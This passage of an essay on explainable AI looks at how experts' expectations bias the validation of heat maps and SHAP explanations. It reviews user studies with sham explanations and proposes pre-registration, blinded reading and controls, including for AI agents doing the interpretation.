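The same thing can happen when researchers use experts to score explanations. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. That result is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease. But this kind of test also rewards methods for confirming what experts already know. A faithful map gets a low score if the network relied on a different part of the image,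 even if that part contains a real sign of disease that radiologists don't know about.

### Ways to break the circle

The simplest remedy is to choose the explanation method, and write down which result would count against the hypothesis, before seeing any results. The agronomist could still try other methods later, but would have to report them all. Domain knowledge can still guide the choice, since a good reason to prefer a method is just as good before the results arrive.

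Another remedy is blind reading. In a study like the one on the pancreas, a pathologist could describe the highlighted patches without knowing which donors had diabetes or which structures the team hoped to find. If the pathologist still picked out fat cells, the team's hopes could not be the reason.

Sham explanations from a network with random weights, which could help to measure a method's hit rate, can also help to test whether a convincing story is evidence that an explanation is real. Suppose specialists find a convincing biological story for 75% of the real maps and 70% of the sham maps. A convincing story would then multiply the odds that a map is real by only 75/70, or about 1.07.

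These precautions guard against misreading e, but they can't make h a good guide to f. If h relies on the darkness of the slides, a blinded reader using a method chosen in advance will correctly report that h relies on darkness.

### What people do with real and sham explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with sham explanations. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Six had a readable additive model, and five had SHAP explanations of an opaque one.

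Kaur and colleagues had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The predicted chance of a high income therefore jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense".

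In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the real explanations. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Both groups were equally confident that the explanations were reasonable and considered the model equally ready to use. One participant who saw a sham SHAP chart said it made "actual sense" that a married, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income. This is probably true, but the participant already knew it.

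The sham charts made people less confident in the *model*. This is partly reassuring, since it means they used their background knowledge to notice that something was wrong. But the models were the same in both groups and only the charts had changed, so people blamed the model h for a fault in the explanation e.

Few participants understood the charts, even though all had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for charts of the whole model. Users of the readable model answered more questions correctly than SHAP users did. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

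Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which people don't know what to look for. They trained networks on images with an added signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) that was linked to one answer. They counted a network as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images switched the network's answer more than 85% of the time. They then tested attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation. One measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, and the other finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

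When researchers knew what to look for, the attribution maps usually revealed the tag, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. A radiologist who saw such a map would recognize that the tag was medically irrelevant but wrongly conclude that the network was using it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the table gives the medians.

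| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warned | Flawed network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning about possible spurious signals, no kind of explanation led people to reject the flawed network conclusively. That is right, since a rating of 3 is neutral. But people who had the maps or concept scores still rated the flawed network a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The influential training images didn't help people tell the networks apart.

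*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as revealing a signal. Someone who can compare explanations from a flawed network and a sound one may see a difference, but a scientist usually has only one network and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

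Neither group of participants closely resembles a biologist studying the pancreas, who would know far more about the subject and perhaps less about SHAP. The experiments therefore don't measure how often specialists make mistakes, but they suggest that domain knowledge helps most when it gives people a specific suspicion to check, such as a tag in the corner of the image, and much less when people judge whether an explanation seems reasonable.

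### False confidence

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that post-hoc explanations can make people overconfident. As Oh reports the argument, this happens because an explanation seems to provide understanding without having a reliable basis, and because of confirmation bias (the tendency to favour whatever supports one's beliefs). *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* gives the example of a heat map, which shows which parts of an image the network relied on. People have to work out what that means, and they tend to choose a meaning that suits them.

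The danger is greater if explanations make errors harder to spot. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on systems that help doctors make decisions, cites experimental evidence that they can. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns that a persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations can still be useful. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, people should use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations in medicine. An obvious defence is that every technology fails in some ways and people can learn to guard against the failures. Experience helped in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, but the tutorial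 wasn't enough.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the worry from individual readers to whole fields of science. They describe three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth*: scientists think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may assume, for instance, that a model must reflect how the data arose because it predicts them well.
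- *Exploratory breadth*: scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- *Objectivity*: scientists think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

An attribution could encourage all three. It is a short list of numbers, and Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple, quantitative explanations. Such explanations tend to make people feel they understand, which doesn't always mean they do. An attribution also ranks only the features that somebody measured. If nobody recorded fungal disease, it can't appear in the ranking of what matters to wheat, and an agronomist who works down the list will never test it.

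Messeri and Crockett's evidence is mostly indirect. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Scientists reading attributions in their own field might be more careful, but Messeri and Crockett think scientists are at risk too, especially when they use AI tools outside their expertise and can't tell when a result is too good to be true.

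Published papers would provide more direct evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that scientists know their analyses describe only a model, but often imply that the effects they find also exist in the world. To measure how often this happens, researchers could take a random sample of papers that use attributions and have two people independently mark each abstract for causal claims, such as "nitrogen increases yield". They would then check whether the study included an experiment or another analysis capable of supporting the claim. Comparing the share of papers with unsupported causal claims across fields would show whether the mistake is less common in fields with more established theory.

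### Whether experts are any better

Oh replies to Ghassemi and colleagues that human experts have the same weaknesses. They suffer from confirmation bias, and they often can't say how they reached a judgement, so they make up a plausible reason afterwards. Oh argues that if these weaknesses were enough to dismiss post-hoc explanations, we would have to dismiss experts' explanations too and rely only on fixed if-then rules.

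However, experts' bias does not excuse the flaws in explanations, and both need to be checked. Scientists face both problems at once because an expert has to interpret the explanation. The method may misdescribe h, and the expert may then misread the description. These errors could cancel out, but confirmation bias makes the expert less likely to catch a mistake that fits their expectations.

Researchers also have options besides trusting explanations or using only fixed rules. Scientists still use experts who are biased, but have them read X-rays without knowing the diagnosis, or ask several for independent opinions. Oh accepts this and says people can develop similar methods for post-hoc explanations. This answers Ghassemi and colleagues better than the comparison with experts does, but it means the explanations deserve trust only when researchers have used such methods.

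Oh's comparison is stronger on another point. People can examine a model in ways they can't examine an expert. Suppose a pathologist says that a slide looks diabetic because of its nerve fibres. Someone could test this by showing the pathologist the same slide with the fibres removed, but the pathologist might remember the slide or guess the purpose of the test. A network can process a thousand altered versions of the slide without any of them affecting its response to the next. Researchers confirmed in this way that lettering on the X-rays changed the COVID-19 networks' predictions.

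This access can also settle some of the disagreements between methods that let the agronomist choose whichever method gives the preferred answer. If two methods disagree about how heavily h relies on nitrogen, the agronomist can vary the nitrogen and run h again, and the result won't depend on what the agronomist hopes to find.

But somebody has to think of the test. The agronomist will probably test nitrogen because they already believe in that explanation, and may never think to test an unknown signal like the blurred background. Running the model also can't correct a specialist's mistaken beliefs about wheat, only those about h.

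### When an AI agent does the interpreting

AI agents can now carry out much of this work, from choosing an explanation method to writing up a hypothesis, which could make the circularity worse. An agent can try hundreds of combinations of methods and settings. With 200 independent tries in the wheat example, at least one would almost certainly rank nitrogen first whether or not nitrogen mattered. An agent that learned agronomy from the published literature may also share agronomists' expectations, so its agreement with them would not be independent.

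On the other hand, the precautions become much easier to take. Software can record every method the agent tries, so readers can see the failures as well as the success. Researchers can compare how two copies of the agent read the same heat map when only one has been told the hypothesis. They can also give an agent a thousand sham maps, more than any pathologist would have the patience to read, and count how many it explains with a convincing story about diabetes.
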